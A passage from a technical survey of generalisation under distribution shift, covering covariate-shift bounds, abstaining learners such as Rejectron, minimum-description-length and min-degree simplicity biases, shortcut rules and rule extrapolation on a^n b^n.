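Given the classical theorem, the bound takes two lines to prove. Suppose a hypothesis h has test error of at least ε, and let E be the event that h is wrong. By the definition of ρ, the probability of E in training is at least ρ(ε) times its probability at test, hence at least ερ(ε). So every hypothesis that is bad at test also has a training error of at least ερ(ε), and the classical theorem shows how many examples expose all such hypotheses. With ερ(ε) in place of ε, that number is

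m ≥ C · VCdim(H) / (ερ(ε)) · log( 1 / (δερ(ε)) ),

where C is a constant. With that many training examples, every consistent hypothesis has test error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose one kind of input makes up 10 percent of the test data and 0.1 percent of the training data. Then ρ(0.1) is at most 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and the bound requires at least about 100 times as many examples as without the shift. With the constants of Blumer and colleagues, a VC dimension of 10 and δ = 0.05, an error of 0.1 takes about 5,600 examples without the shift and about 1.1 million with ρ = 0.01. The increase exceeds a factor of 100 because of the logarithm in the bound. A hypothesis that is wrong on exactly these inputs has about a 5 percent chance of fitting 3,000 random training examples. If the inputs made up 10 percent of the training data too, 29 examples would be enough to rule it out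 equally reliably, so the factor of 100 is not just slack in the proof.

The weight ratio applies to the earlier example, in which 95 percent of training strings have n up to 5, the rest have n from 6 to 25, and the test reverses the proportions. If the distribution within each group stays the same, the ratio is smallest for events among the longer strings, and ρ is 0.05/0.95, or about 1/19. This requires nineteen times as much data, plus a bit more for the logarithm, which one could often collect.

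The bound can still give a guarantee when a small fraction of test inputs are entirely new. Suppose 99 percent of test strings come from the training distribution and 1 percent are longer than any training string. If an event has test probability 5 percent, familiar strings account for at least 4 percentage points of it, so ρ(0.05) is about 0.81, and reaching 5 percent error takes only slightly more data than before. But ρ(0.01) is 0, because the longer strings have probability 1 percent at test and 0 in training. The required number of examples is then infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee of reaching 1 percent error.

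If every test string is longer than every training string, ρ(ε) is 0 for every ε. The same is true if every test photo has a yellow pixel and no training photo does. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the weight-ratio bound leaves out most cases of interest, and they use it mainly as a building block.

### Rules that depend on few features

The yellow pixel makes ρ zero because the infimum covers all events, including those unrelated to cats and dogs. To exclude such events, Aaronson and colleagues assume that each input is a list of n features and that the rule depends on at most k of them. They call such a function k-sparse. The learner is given k but not which features matter.

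Let f be the rule and h a k-sparse hypothesis that fits the training data. Let A be the set of all features that f or h uses, at most 2k of them. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of functions that the learner allows on any fixed k features. The theorem is that with

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has error at most ε on every test distribution that has the same joint distribution of the features in A as the training distribution. The other features can change in any way at all.

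Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If these features have the same joint distribution in training and test, h and f disagree with the same probability in both, so the classical theorem's bound for the training distribution also holds for the test distribution. The term k log n appears because the learner doesn't know which features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose them, and a union of M classes, each with VC dimension at most d, has VC dimension at most 4d + 10 ln M. For arbitrary functions of 3 yes/no features, d is 8, so the union has VC dimension at most 239 with a thousand features to choose from and at most 446 with a million.

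A learned rule can fail on test data even when the features of the true rule keep their distribution, as the pixel example shows. Call the cat-or-dog feature x₁ and the pixel x₂, so that the true rule f is x₁. The hypothesis h = x₁ XOR x₂ fits the training data but is wrong on every photo with a yellow pixel. With k = 2, both functions are in the class, and the theorem holds for each, but for different test distributions. If the learner returns x₁, the guarantee covers any change in x₂, but if it returns x₁ XOR x₂, the guarantee covers only test distributions with the same joint distribution of x₁ and x₂ as in training.

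With k = 1, the class excludes the XOR function, and sparsity excludes both grue (which depends on time as well as on the kind of gem) and the pixel in the same way. But preferring few features doesn't protect against a single misleading feature. Suppose x₁ and x₃ always agree in training and are independent at test, and each is 1 half the time in both training and test. Then h = x₃ is as sparse as the rule and fits all the training data, but it is wrong on half of the test inputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the joint distribution of x₁ and x₃ has changed. The example also shows that comparing the features one at a time can't establish that the condition holds. Since A includes the unknown features of f, a learner generally can't check the condition. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why a rule carried over to new inputs than for certifying beforehand that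 it will.

For aⁿbⁿ, the guarantee depends on the choice of features. If the features are the letters at each position, the rule depends on every position, and a longer string has positions that no training string had. Suppose instead that the features include the number of a's minus the number of b's, and whether any b comes before an a. Membership depends only on these two features, so supplying them already solves most of the learning problem. If the training set has labelled strings both in and out of the language, and the two features have the same joint distribution in short training strings as in long test strings, the theorem covers strings of any length for every hypothesis that uses only these features. A function with a cut-off at n = 25 also uses the length, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it.

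The distribution of the features in A can differ between training and test, as long as the weight ratio computed for these features alone is at least some r > 0. In that case, rε replaces ε in the required number of examples. If half of the training photos and 95 percent of the test photos show cats, and every test photo has a yellow pixel, the weight ratio is 0 for whole photos but 0.5/0.95, about 0.53, for the cat-or-dog feature alone. A learner restricted to functions of that feature therefore needs about twice as many examples as it would if the feature's distributions matched.

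### Directions instead of features

Whether a rule is sparse depends on the coordinates used for the inputs. Rotating the coordinates turns a rule that uses one feature into a rule that uses many, and the first layer of a neural network typically mixes all its inputs this way. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, which are functions of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the n input numbers to k weighted sums. The rule can depend on all n inputs, but only through these k sums. The extended theorem requires the training and test inputs to have the same distribution after projection onto the subspace that the weights of f and h together span.

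There are infinitely many choices of W, so the counting argument for sparse rules no longer works, and a simple g is not enough to keep the class small. For example, let g be the function that outputs 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd, and 0 otherwise. The class containing only g has VC dimension 0, but the class of functions g(w·x), for all directions w in two or more dimensions, has infinite VC dimension. This is because m points at distances 2, 4, 8, …, 2ᵐ along one axis can be given any labels b₁, …, bₘ by choosing w so that its component along that axis is 0.b₁b₂…bₘ in binary. Multiplying this component by 2ⁱ moves bᵢ to just before the binary point, where it determines whether the whole-number part is odd.

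The VC dimension is finite if g combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree, which covers classifiers built from networks with the common ReLU activation. The bound then grows in proportion to kn, compared with k log n for sparse rules. Some of this growth is unavoidable, since linear classifiers through the origin are subspace juntas with k = 1 and have VC dimension n. With a thousand features, not having to know the right coordinates can therefore raise the VC dimension from at most about 70, plus a term for the functions on one feature, to a thousand or more.

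### Imperfect labels and a test on income data

So far some function in the class has been right on every input. In the agnostic setting the labels can be arbitrary, and a guarantee can only be relative to how well the class does. Let opt be the lowest training error in the class, λ the lowest sum of training and test error as before, and f\* a function that achieves λ. Aaronson and colleagues show that a hypothesis h that minimises the error on enough training examples has

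test error ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

where r is a lower bound on the weight ratio for the features that h or f\* uses. The number of examples now grows with 1/(rε)² instead of 1/(rε). Dividing by r does more damage. With opt = 0.02, λ = 0.05 and r = 1, the bound is 7 percent plus ε, but with r = 0.1 it is 70 percent plus ε. More data reduces only ε.

They illustrate sparsity with US census data from 2024. They train a model on 81,451 people in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and test it on 58,797 people in Texas. The inputs have 711 columns, 287 of which belong to the ten features standard for this task. The model is logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer columns in use. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) for four of the 17 penalty strengths they tried,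 averaged over five runs.

| Columns in use | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Increasing the number of columns from 102 to 702 lowers performance in Texas by almost ten points but makes no visible difference in California. At around 100 columns, the model also starts to use features whose distributions differ more between the states. Someone with only the Californian data would have chosen the model with 449 columns, which performs only about half a point worse in Texas than the best model there.

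This mildly supports the theory. As Aaronson and colleagues point out, they compare the features one at a time, whereas the theorem is about joint distributions, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. Some of the loss may also come from how the categories were coded, since the model had no columns for categories that occur only in Texas.

### Learners that may decline to answer

All of these guarantees hold only if the distributions are similar in some way that the learner can't fully check. An alternative is to let the learner see the unlabelled test inputs and abstain on some of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this PQ learning, after a training distribution P and any test distribution Q. The learner receives m labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will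 be used. With high probability, the chance that a test input is in S and h misclassifies it, plus the chance that a fresh *training* input is outside S, must be at most ε.

The definition does not limit the fraction of test inputs the learner rejects, because no such limit is possible for arbitrary Q. For a given Q, this fraction is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If P and Q have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the learner may reject every test input.

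Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Find a hypothesis h that fits the training examples.
2. Look for another function c in the class that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a c, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

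Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the inputs that it accepts but h gets wrong make up at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. Otherwise the true rule would have been a suitable c, and the algorithm would have run another round. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and an argument like the classical one shows that it rarely rejects fresh inputs from P.

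Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for a class of VC dimension d and m examples of each kind, the error and rejection rates are of order √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. Without a shift, the error is of order d/m. With d = 10 and a million examples of each kind, their explicit formula guarantees at most 3.4 percent rejections on P and 6.8 percent errors on Q, while the classical bound without a shift gives an error of about 0.1 percent. They also prove that no learner can beat the rate √(d/m) for every class.

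*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the learner needs to see the test inputs. If it fixed S beforehand, an adversary who found one accepted input that h gets wrong could fill the test with copies of it. When the learner sees the test inputs as a batch, the copies form a cluster that it can reject. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this approach with a classifier for handwritten lower-case letters. In one experiment they added many copies of the letters it got wrong, and in another they mixed in capitals. A variant of Rejectron that doesn't use the labels kept accuracy high, and most of what it rejected was repeated errors or capitals.

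On the photos with a yellow pixel, Rejectron behaves differently from a learner biased toward sparse rules. If the class contains both x and x XOR y, step 2 finds whichever of the two is not h, and the algorithm rejects every yellow-pixel photo, so it makes no mistakes but is useless on that test. If the class contains only functions of one feature, and no other feature tracks the labels, there is no suitable c and the learner answers correctly. A learner that can abstain therefore still needs an inductive bias. Without one, it abstains where it would otherwise guess.

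Rejectron can require a lot of computation because steps 1 and 2 both involve finding the function in the class with the fewest errors on a given set of labelled examples, which is intractable for many classes. Kalai and Kanade showed in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) that PQ learning is exactly as hard as "reliable" learning, in which the learner must also say when it doesn't know. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which adapts Rejectron to imitating an expert over many steps, places the difficulty between that of ordinary learning with perfect labels and that of agnostic learning. Even for conjunctions ("feature 3 and feature 8 are both present"), an efficient PQ learner would solve a problem that researchers believe takes more than polynomial time.

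More recent algorithms avoid this by assuming a well-behaved training distribution, while still assuming nothing about the test distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), by Goel, Shetty and colleagues, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) both take this approach. The algorithm in the second paper discards suspicious test inputs in rounds. Each round removes at least a fixed fraction Δ of the inputs, so there are at most 1/Δ rounds.

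### Learners that may reject the whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) weakens the requirement by letting the learner reject the test set as a whole. If the learner accepts, it must return a classifier with test error at most ε. It must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution. Both conditions must hold with high probability. The learner may reject whenever the distributions differ, even if the difference is small or irrelevant.

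Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k input coordinates. The learner rejects if any moment of the test inputs is far from the corresponding training moment. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the prediction. This works for rules that lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared difference on the training inputs is small. That squared difference is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, the two polynomials are about as close on the test inputs as on the training inputs.

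With n input coordinates, the running time is about n^k. When the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, learning linear classifiers takes time n^O(log 1/ε) if a perfect one exists, and about n^(1/ε²) if the labels are arbitrary. Learning decision trees with s nodes on uniformly random bits takes time n^O(log(s/ε)). For some classes, learning with the test takes far longer than ordinary learning. Monotone functions (where switching an input from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0) can ordinarily be learned in time exponential in about √n, but any learner that provides this certificate needs time exponential in n.

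With imperfect labels, the standard guarantee for such learners is a test error of at most λ + opt + ε. That is a bit disappointing when there is no shift. If the best function in the class is wrong 5 percent of the time, then λ is 10 percent and the bound is 15 percent plus ε, three times what an ordinary agnostic learner achieves. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, published in November 2026, removes the term opt by giving the learner a different target. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

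sup ( Pr_test[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_train[y ≠ f(x)] ),

where the supremum runs over all f in the class and y is the training label. If it is small, then every f that fits the training labels well also agrees with h on most test inputs. To bound the test error, take f to be the function that achieves λ. At test, h is wrong only where f is wrong or where h and f disagree, and the disagreement is at most the training error of f plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The test error of h is therefore at most λ plus that error.

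The definition doesn't involve test labels, so a learner can try to satisfy it directly. It first finds a (possibly randomised) h that meets the condition on the training distribution, then checks that a version of the discrepancy with h held fixed is small. In the example, the bound falls from 15 to 10 percent. Stavropoulos obtains the remaining improvement indirectly, through a reduction that turns any learner of this kind into an ordinary agnostic learner with error close to opt.

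The reduction also extends known hardness results to the new setting. For linear classifiers and Gaussian training inputs, every algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages needs time n^Ω(1/ε), and the best known method takes about n^(1/ε²). Stavropoulos also shows that the number of examples needed depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels on random inputs. If m examples are enough to reduce that complexity to about ε, the learner needs at least about √m examples, and roughly m are enough.

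None of these results is about transformers, and on longer strings the guarantees lead the learner to reject the test set. Suppose again that the training strings are aⁿbⁿ with n up to 25, and that all the test strings have larger n. The intended rule and the function with a cut-off at 25 disagree on every test string. Any classifier's rates of disagreement with these two functions add up to 1, so it disagrees with at least one of them on at least half the test strings. If both functions are in the class, a learner that guarantees an error below one half has to reject this test set, no matter how large the set is or how long the learner computes.

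## Preferring the simplest rule that fits the data

A learner that has to answer on every input must choose between the intended rule for aⁿbⁿ and the same rule with a cut-off at n = 25. In most languages for writing down rules, the cut-off makes the description longer, so a learner that returns the shortest rule that fits the data would return the intended one and be right for every n.

### Minimum description length

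*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimum-description-length (MDL) learner, which returns the rule with the shortest description among those that are right on every training example. Descriptions are written in a fixed language, where each rule h takes L(h) bits and the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all rules is at most 1. This bound on the sum holds whenever no description is the beginning of another, and it implies that at most 2ᵏ rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer.

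Suppose the m training inputs are independent draws from a distribution D. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule ĥ that the learner returns satisfies

error of ĥ ≤ ( L(ĥ)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / m

on fresh inputs from D. The intended rule f also fits the data, so L(ĥ) is at most L(f), and the bound still holds with L(f) in place of L(ĥ).

The proof refines the one for finite classes by giving each rule h its own error threshold, ε_h = (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. A rule with error above its threshold fits all m examples with probability at most e^(−m·ε_h), which equals δ·2^(−L(h)). These probabilities add up to at most δ, even if there are infinitely many rules. For a rule of 100 bits, about 7,200 examples are enough for an error of 1 percent with δ = 0.05.

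Choosing from many more rules takes relatively few extra examples. If all rules in a finite class H have the same length, that length is log₂|H|, so making the class a million times larger adds log₂(10⁶), or about 20 bits, to each rule. For an error of 1 percent, this means about 1,400 more examples. Similarly, if a more general language makes no description more than C times longer, the bound grows by at most a factor of about C. Yang and colleagues conclude that for familiar inputs, a learner mainly needs a language in which some good rule is short, and what else the language can express matters little.

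The choice of description language can matter a lot for unfamiliar inputs, because it determines whether "green" or "grue" is the shorter rule. It also matters there because the error bound covers only inputs drawn from the training distribution D.

### When the shortest rule is the intended one

With two further assumptions, the same bound gives a guarantee for every input, including inputs that had no chance of appearing in training. First, f must be strictly shorter than every other rule that agrees with it on the whole training support. Second, any rule no longer than f that disagrees with it somewhere on the support must disagree with it on a randomly drawn training input with probability at least p. Once m is larger than (L(f)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/p, the bound puts the error of ĥ below p. So ĥ agrees with f on the whole support, and by the first assumption it is f. With a 100-bit rule, p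 = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 72,000 examples. A smaller p requires more data, but no amount of data helps if the first assumption is false.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, work out a similar guarantee for models with continuous weights. They measure the simplicity of a weight vector β by a function R(β) that is convex and smooth and is 0 when all weights are 0. Their standard example is the sum of the squared weights. Typically many weight vectors achieve the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. Ge and colleagues assume that the true one, β\*, has the smallest R among them. Their learner (the regularised maximum-likelihood estimator) minimises

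average loss on the m examples + λ·R(β),

where λ sets the strength of the preference for simplicity.

In the *constant-gap* setting, every rival that is equally good in training has an R at least Δ larger than that of β\*. Chance differences in the average loss are of order √(log m / m), so λΔ has to be larger than that to stop a rival from winning by luck. But the penalty also pulls the estimate away from β\* by an amount proportional to λ, which raises the test loss by an amount proportional to λ². Setting λ to a constant times (1/Δ)·√(log m / m) gives, for large enough m,

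excess test loss ≤ (c₁ + c₂/Δ²)·(log m)/m.

Here c₁ is large if the training inputs provide little information about the weights that matter most at test time, and c₂ depends on how strongly the penalty distorts those weights. Halving the gap quadruples the second term.

In the *vanishing-gap* setting, the rivals form a continuous surface that includes β\*, so some of them are almost as simple as β\*. Ge and colleagues assume that a rival whose R exceeds that of β\* by a small amount Δ lies within distance Δ^τ of β\*, for some τ of at least 9. The excess test loss then falls as m^(−1 + 2/(3τ)), up to a logarithmic factor. This rate is about m^(−0.93) for τ = 9 and approaches 1/m as τ grows.

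That condition conflicts with the smoothness of R. Let R be the sum of squared weights and let β\* have length 1. A rival with Δ = 0.1 would have to lie within 10⁻⁹ of β\*, but R can change by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ over that distance. The mismatch is worse for smaller Δ, so no continuous surface of rivals can satisfy the condition as stated, and the argument has to rely on the constant-gap theorem.

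The constant-gap theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary neural networks either. Swapping two hidden units gives a different weight vector with the same outputs and the same R, so the gap is zero. Ge and colleagues discuss a simpler case, in which β and −β are equivalent, and expect their results to extend if equivalent weight vectors are treated as the same.

A small experiment supports the assumption that the true model is the simplest. A two-layer network learned to copy its input near four corners of a cube, and then also copied correctly near the other four. Over a hundred other networks, trained to copy near the first four corners and do something else near the rest, had larger sums of squared weights. However, copying is a linear function, which a penalty on squared weights would be expected to favour. The experiment provides little evidence about rules like aⁿbⁿ, where one extra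 letter changes the answer.

### The lowest-degree polynomial that fits

Ordinary training can favour simple functions even without an explicit penalty. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied this for functions of n inputs that are each +1 or −1. In their "generalization on the unseen" setting, the learner sees all inputs in one part of the domain and none in the rest. This removes sampling error, so only the learner's inductive bias determines its answers on the unseen part.

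Any function of inputs that are each +1 or −1 is a sum of monomials (products of distinct inputs) with fixed coefficients. The majority of three votes, for example, is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), which has degree 3 because its largest monomial has three inputs. The min-degree interpolator is the unique function that fits all seen inputs and has the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down, and so on.

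Suppose x₂ is 1 throughout training and the label always equals x₁. Then (1 − a)·x₁ + a·x₁x₂ fits the data for every value of a. A learner that picks the min-degree interpolator, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits, chooses x₁ (a = 0). It is right everywhere if the true rule is x₁, but if the rule is x₁x₂ it is wrong on every unseen input, because x₂ is −1 there and the correct label is −x₁.

This is the red pixel puzzle in different notation, where x₁ is cat or dog, x₂ is the pixel's colour and x₁x₂ is the XOR function. A learner with a min-degree bias ignores the pixel whether or not it matters. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the same applies to positions in a string. If all inputs after some position are constant in training, the min-degree interpolator doesn't depend on them, so it fails on every rule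 that uses them.

The reason for the bias is clearest in the random features model, a simplified neural network. It computes a weighted sum of many fixed random functions of the input, and training changes only the weights. A typical random function contains each monomial of k inputs with a squared coefficient of order n^(−k), so representing such a monomial takes squared weights whose sum is of order nᵏ. Gradient descent from zero weights converges to the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example, that sum is roughly (1 − a)²·n + a²·n². If the constants at the two degrees are equal, the minimum is at a = 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.06 for 15 inputs and goes to 0 as n grows.

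The theorems cover far fewer models than the experiments:

| Model | Evidence from Abbe and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | theorem, for rules that use a bounded number of inputs as n grows | min-degree interpolator |
| Diagonal linear networks; two-layer linear networks | theorems, for linear rules with one constant input and small initial weights | almost ignores the constant input |
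| Deeper fully connected linear networks | conjecture and experiments | the same |
| Transformer with attention in both directions | experiments | very close to the min-degree interpolator |
| Network with four hidden layers; two-layer mean-field network | experiments | a mixture that includes higher-degree terms |
| Transformer with attention to earlier positions only | experiments | depends on where the relevant inputs are |

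The random-features theorem also requires a suitable activation function, the non-linear function inside each random feature. If that function squares its input, there is no bias toward degree 1 over degree 2, and with the common ReLU the bias toward low degree is weaker. The linear networks can't represent x₁x₂, so the theorems about them concern only whether the network relies on the constant input or on its built-in constant term.

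In one experiment, a transformer with attention in both directions was trained to compute the product x₁x₂ from 15 inputs without ever seeing x₁ = x₂ = −1. It learned a function close to the min-degree interpolator x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing combination, where the correct answer is 1.

Chatbots mostly use attention to earlier positions only, and the results for that kind of attention are less consistent. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers on products of two out of 16 inputs, with one of the two always 1. Without explicit information about positions, the coefficient a of the product was 0.55 when the relevant inputs came first and the first was constant, but −0.02 when the second was constant. At a = 0.55, the two terms nearly cancel on unseen inputs, so the output is close to 0. With position information, a was at most 0.17 in the placements they tried. Irrelevant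 inputs also affect which function is learned. On a product of four inputs with one held constant, the two-way transformer almost recovered the full product when there were no other inputs, but learned the lower-degree function when a few irrelevant ones were added.

Outside ±1 inputs, degree predicts less. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, proved that random features models keep the bias if the random weights are very small, or if the inputs are complex roots of unity (which generalise ±1). In other cases they found that it can fail. They trained a transformer on the product x₁x₂ with inputs −1, 0 and 1, showing it only cases in which x₁ or x₂ was 1. The lowest-degree fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the transformer learned something very close to

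½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On all nine combinations of x₁ and x₂, this polynomial equals the smaller of the two numbers. So the transformer did find a function that is simple to describe, though neither the one of lowest degree nor the intended one, since the smaller of −1 and −1 is −1 and their product is 1.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Yang and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all training inputs and has a shorter description. If a shortcut exists, the MDL learner never returns the intended rule.

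In the first example, the rule accepts strings of the form 0ⁿ1ⁿ with n ≥ 1, and the training set consists of all strings of 0s and 1s up to length 4. Only two of these 31 strings, 01 and 0011, qualify. A lookup table that accepts exactly those two strings fits the data. The table may well be shorter than a rule that checks the order of the symbols and compares two counts, but it rejects every longer string in the language.

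Collecting more examples helps only if they are longer than 4 symbols, because the training set already contains every example up to that length. A table of all accepted strings up to n = N takes N(N + 1) symbols, which is 6 for N = 2 and 650 for N = 25. If the general rule takes 100 bits and each symbol takes one bit, the table is longer than the rule from N = 10 onwards. A rule with a cut-off doesn't need the table, but it is normally longer than the general rule because it has to specify both that rule and the cut-off.

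The second example is about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In each training graph, two nodes are marked s and t. Each positive example is one cycle with s and t opposite each other, and each negative example is two separate cycles with one marked node on each. The intended rule is that s and t lie on the same cycle at a distance of half its length. But the rule "s and t are connected" also fits all the training graphs, and is usually simpler. This simpler rule fails on a six-node cycle in which s and t are neighbours.

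Unlike the lookup table, this shortcut doesn't get longer as the training inputs grow. Adding a million larger graphs of the same two kinds wouldn't rule it out, but adding a single cycle with s and t next to each other, labelled negative, would.

More data of the same kind helps against shortcuts that sometimes fail in training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, consider an MDL learner that may return an imperfect rule but must also count the bits needed to correct its predictions. With m training examples, the learner minimizes the rule's description length plus m times its extra bits per example. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and needs no extra bits. The learner prefers the shortcut up to 1,500 examples and the intended rule after that. If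 the shortcut never fails in training, as in both examples from Yang and colleagues, the learner never switches.

Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite danger. With enough data, the learner can replace the intended rule with a longer one that predicts slightly better by exploiting quirks of the training data's sources. They tested this on images of handwritten digits with added misleading colours and watermarks. As the training set grew, neural networks came to rely on different features, in the order the theory predicted.

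Yang and colleagues also found direct evidence that transformers follow shortcuts. They trained a six-layer transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step, with all the intermediate steps visible. In each of six training sets, some other feature of the text always determined the answer. In one, for example, an intermediate value always equalled the final answer. They then broke that link in the test data. In all six cases, accuracy was at least 99.7 percent on familiar data but fell to between 0.3 and 14.7 percent on the test. Between 70 and 99 percent of the test answers matched those the shortcut would give. A version of the model that is given only the current subproblem, and so can't use these features, did much better. The experiment shows that the transformer preferred the planted rules, but it doesn't establish that this was because they were shorter, since it didn't measure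 description lengths.

### Simplicity in the learner's own language

All the positive results above assume that the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, by the learner's own measure. For the MDL learner, the measure is bits in a chosen language; for Ge and colleagues, it is a function of the weights; and for the random features model, it is roughly the degree. People's sense of which rule is simple matters only if it matches the learner's measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider one way to motivate a bias toward simple rules, which is to suppose that the world produces data with the relevant kind of simplicity.

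The language aⁿbⁿ shows how much the measure of simplicity matters. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it counts correctly for every n. They also trained LSTMs of the same kind on strings with n up to 21, and the best of these first failed at n = 73. The hand-built network is not an optimum of the usual training loss, even with a penalty on the absolute or squared weights, so a training procedure that minimised any of these objectives perfectly would still move away from it.

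The hand-built network came out as an optimum when the penalty was description length. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. A weight of 1 therefore takes fewer bits than 0.371, whereas a penalty on squared weights is larger for 1. They tested for an optimum by scanning the weights around the network along random directions. One better point is enough to show that the network is not an optimum, but finding none is weaker evidence that it is one, because the scan could have missed a better point.

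Description length is hard to optimise by gradient descent because it changes in jumps as the weights change, which leaves no useful gradient. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) instead used an evolutionary method to search for small networks. They proved that some of the resulting networks, including those for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, are correct on inputs of any length. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), the search failed on properly nested brackets of two kinds.

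Changing the architecture can also change which rule is simplest for the learner. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, trained transformers on the product of two ±1 inputs with one combination left out. In all five runs, the standard transformer got every seen input right and every unseen input wrong. Accuracy on unseen inputs rose to 100 percent when they added a trainable term to the attention scores that initially favoured the interaction between the two relevant inputs. It stayed at 0 when they instead set the initial attention weights to produce the same pattern, apparently because training erased the pattern. Ma and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each task using their knowledge of which inputs the rule combines, information that the training data didn't contain.

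## Completing prompts that already break part of the rule

The prompt bbaab already breaks the aⁿbⁿ constraint that every a comes before every b, but a model can still complete it with equal numbers of a's and b's. To test for such *rule extrapolation*, Mészáros and colleagues train a model on strings that obey two constraints, give it a prompt that breaks one, and check whether the completed string obeys the other.

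For aⁿbⁿ, the main score measures whether the whole string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and a second score measures whether the a's come before the b's in the completion only.

| Completion of bbaab | Counts match overall | Completion itself in order |
|---|---|---|
| none (end at once) | no | yes |
| b | no | yes |
| a | yes | yes |
| aab | yes | yes |
| aba | yes | no |

Every completion that matches the counts contains an a after a b, which never happens in training. The prompt baa is easier in this respect, because adding a single b balances it.

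### Why the loss leaves these completions open

The usual training loss on a string x₁…x_T is

−Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁),

where q is the model and the sum runs over the positions in the string. Each term depends on the model's prediction after some beginning of a training string. Since no training string begins with bbaab, q's prediction after bbaab appears in no term. The same is true of the test loss if the test strings come from the training distribution p.

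The expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, which is zero exactly when q assigns the same probabilities as p to all strings. Suppose q₁ and q₂ both do this, but after bbaab, q₁ writes a and then ends the string, while q₂ ends it at once. Both models have the lowest possible loss, and even infinitely many strings from p would not distinguish them. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, therefore call rule extrapolation *non-identifiable*. If a trained model does make the numbers of a's and b's equal, the explanation has to include its inductive bias.

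They illustrate this by training transformers on aⁿbⁿ in three ways. With ordinary training, the models gave balanced completions to 43.7 percent of broken prompts, averaged over 20 random seeds. The "oracle" version added a loss term that rewarded balanced completions of broken prompts, and the average rose to 83 percent. The "adversarial" version rewarded unbalanced completions instead, and the average fell to 0. The losses on ordinary strings were close, at 0.0215, 0.0199 and 0.0223 respectively, but the models with lower loss also extrapolated better. This makes the experiment a slightly imperfect illustration of the mathematical argument, though the argument doesn't depend on it.

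In real text, few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to very unlikely prompts, using in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from n worked examples in its prompt. Earlier work proved that a model that exactly matches a certain kind of training distribution gives the right answer once n is large enough. Reizinger and colleagues alter such a model only on prompts with n examples, shifting probability from the best answer to the second-best until the second-best is slightly more probable. This adds at most about one bit of loss each time such a prompt occurs, and the probability of such prompts shrinks exponentially as n grows. If one training document in a million has this form, the average loss rises by at most about a millionth of a bit per document, but the model gets all of these prompts wrong.

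This proves that such models exist, but not that training would produce one. Each altered model also fails only for its own value of n.

### Six languages and five architectures

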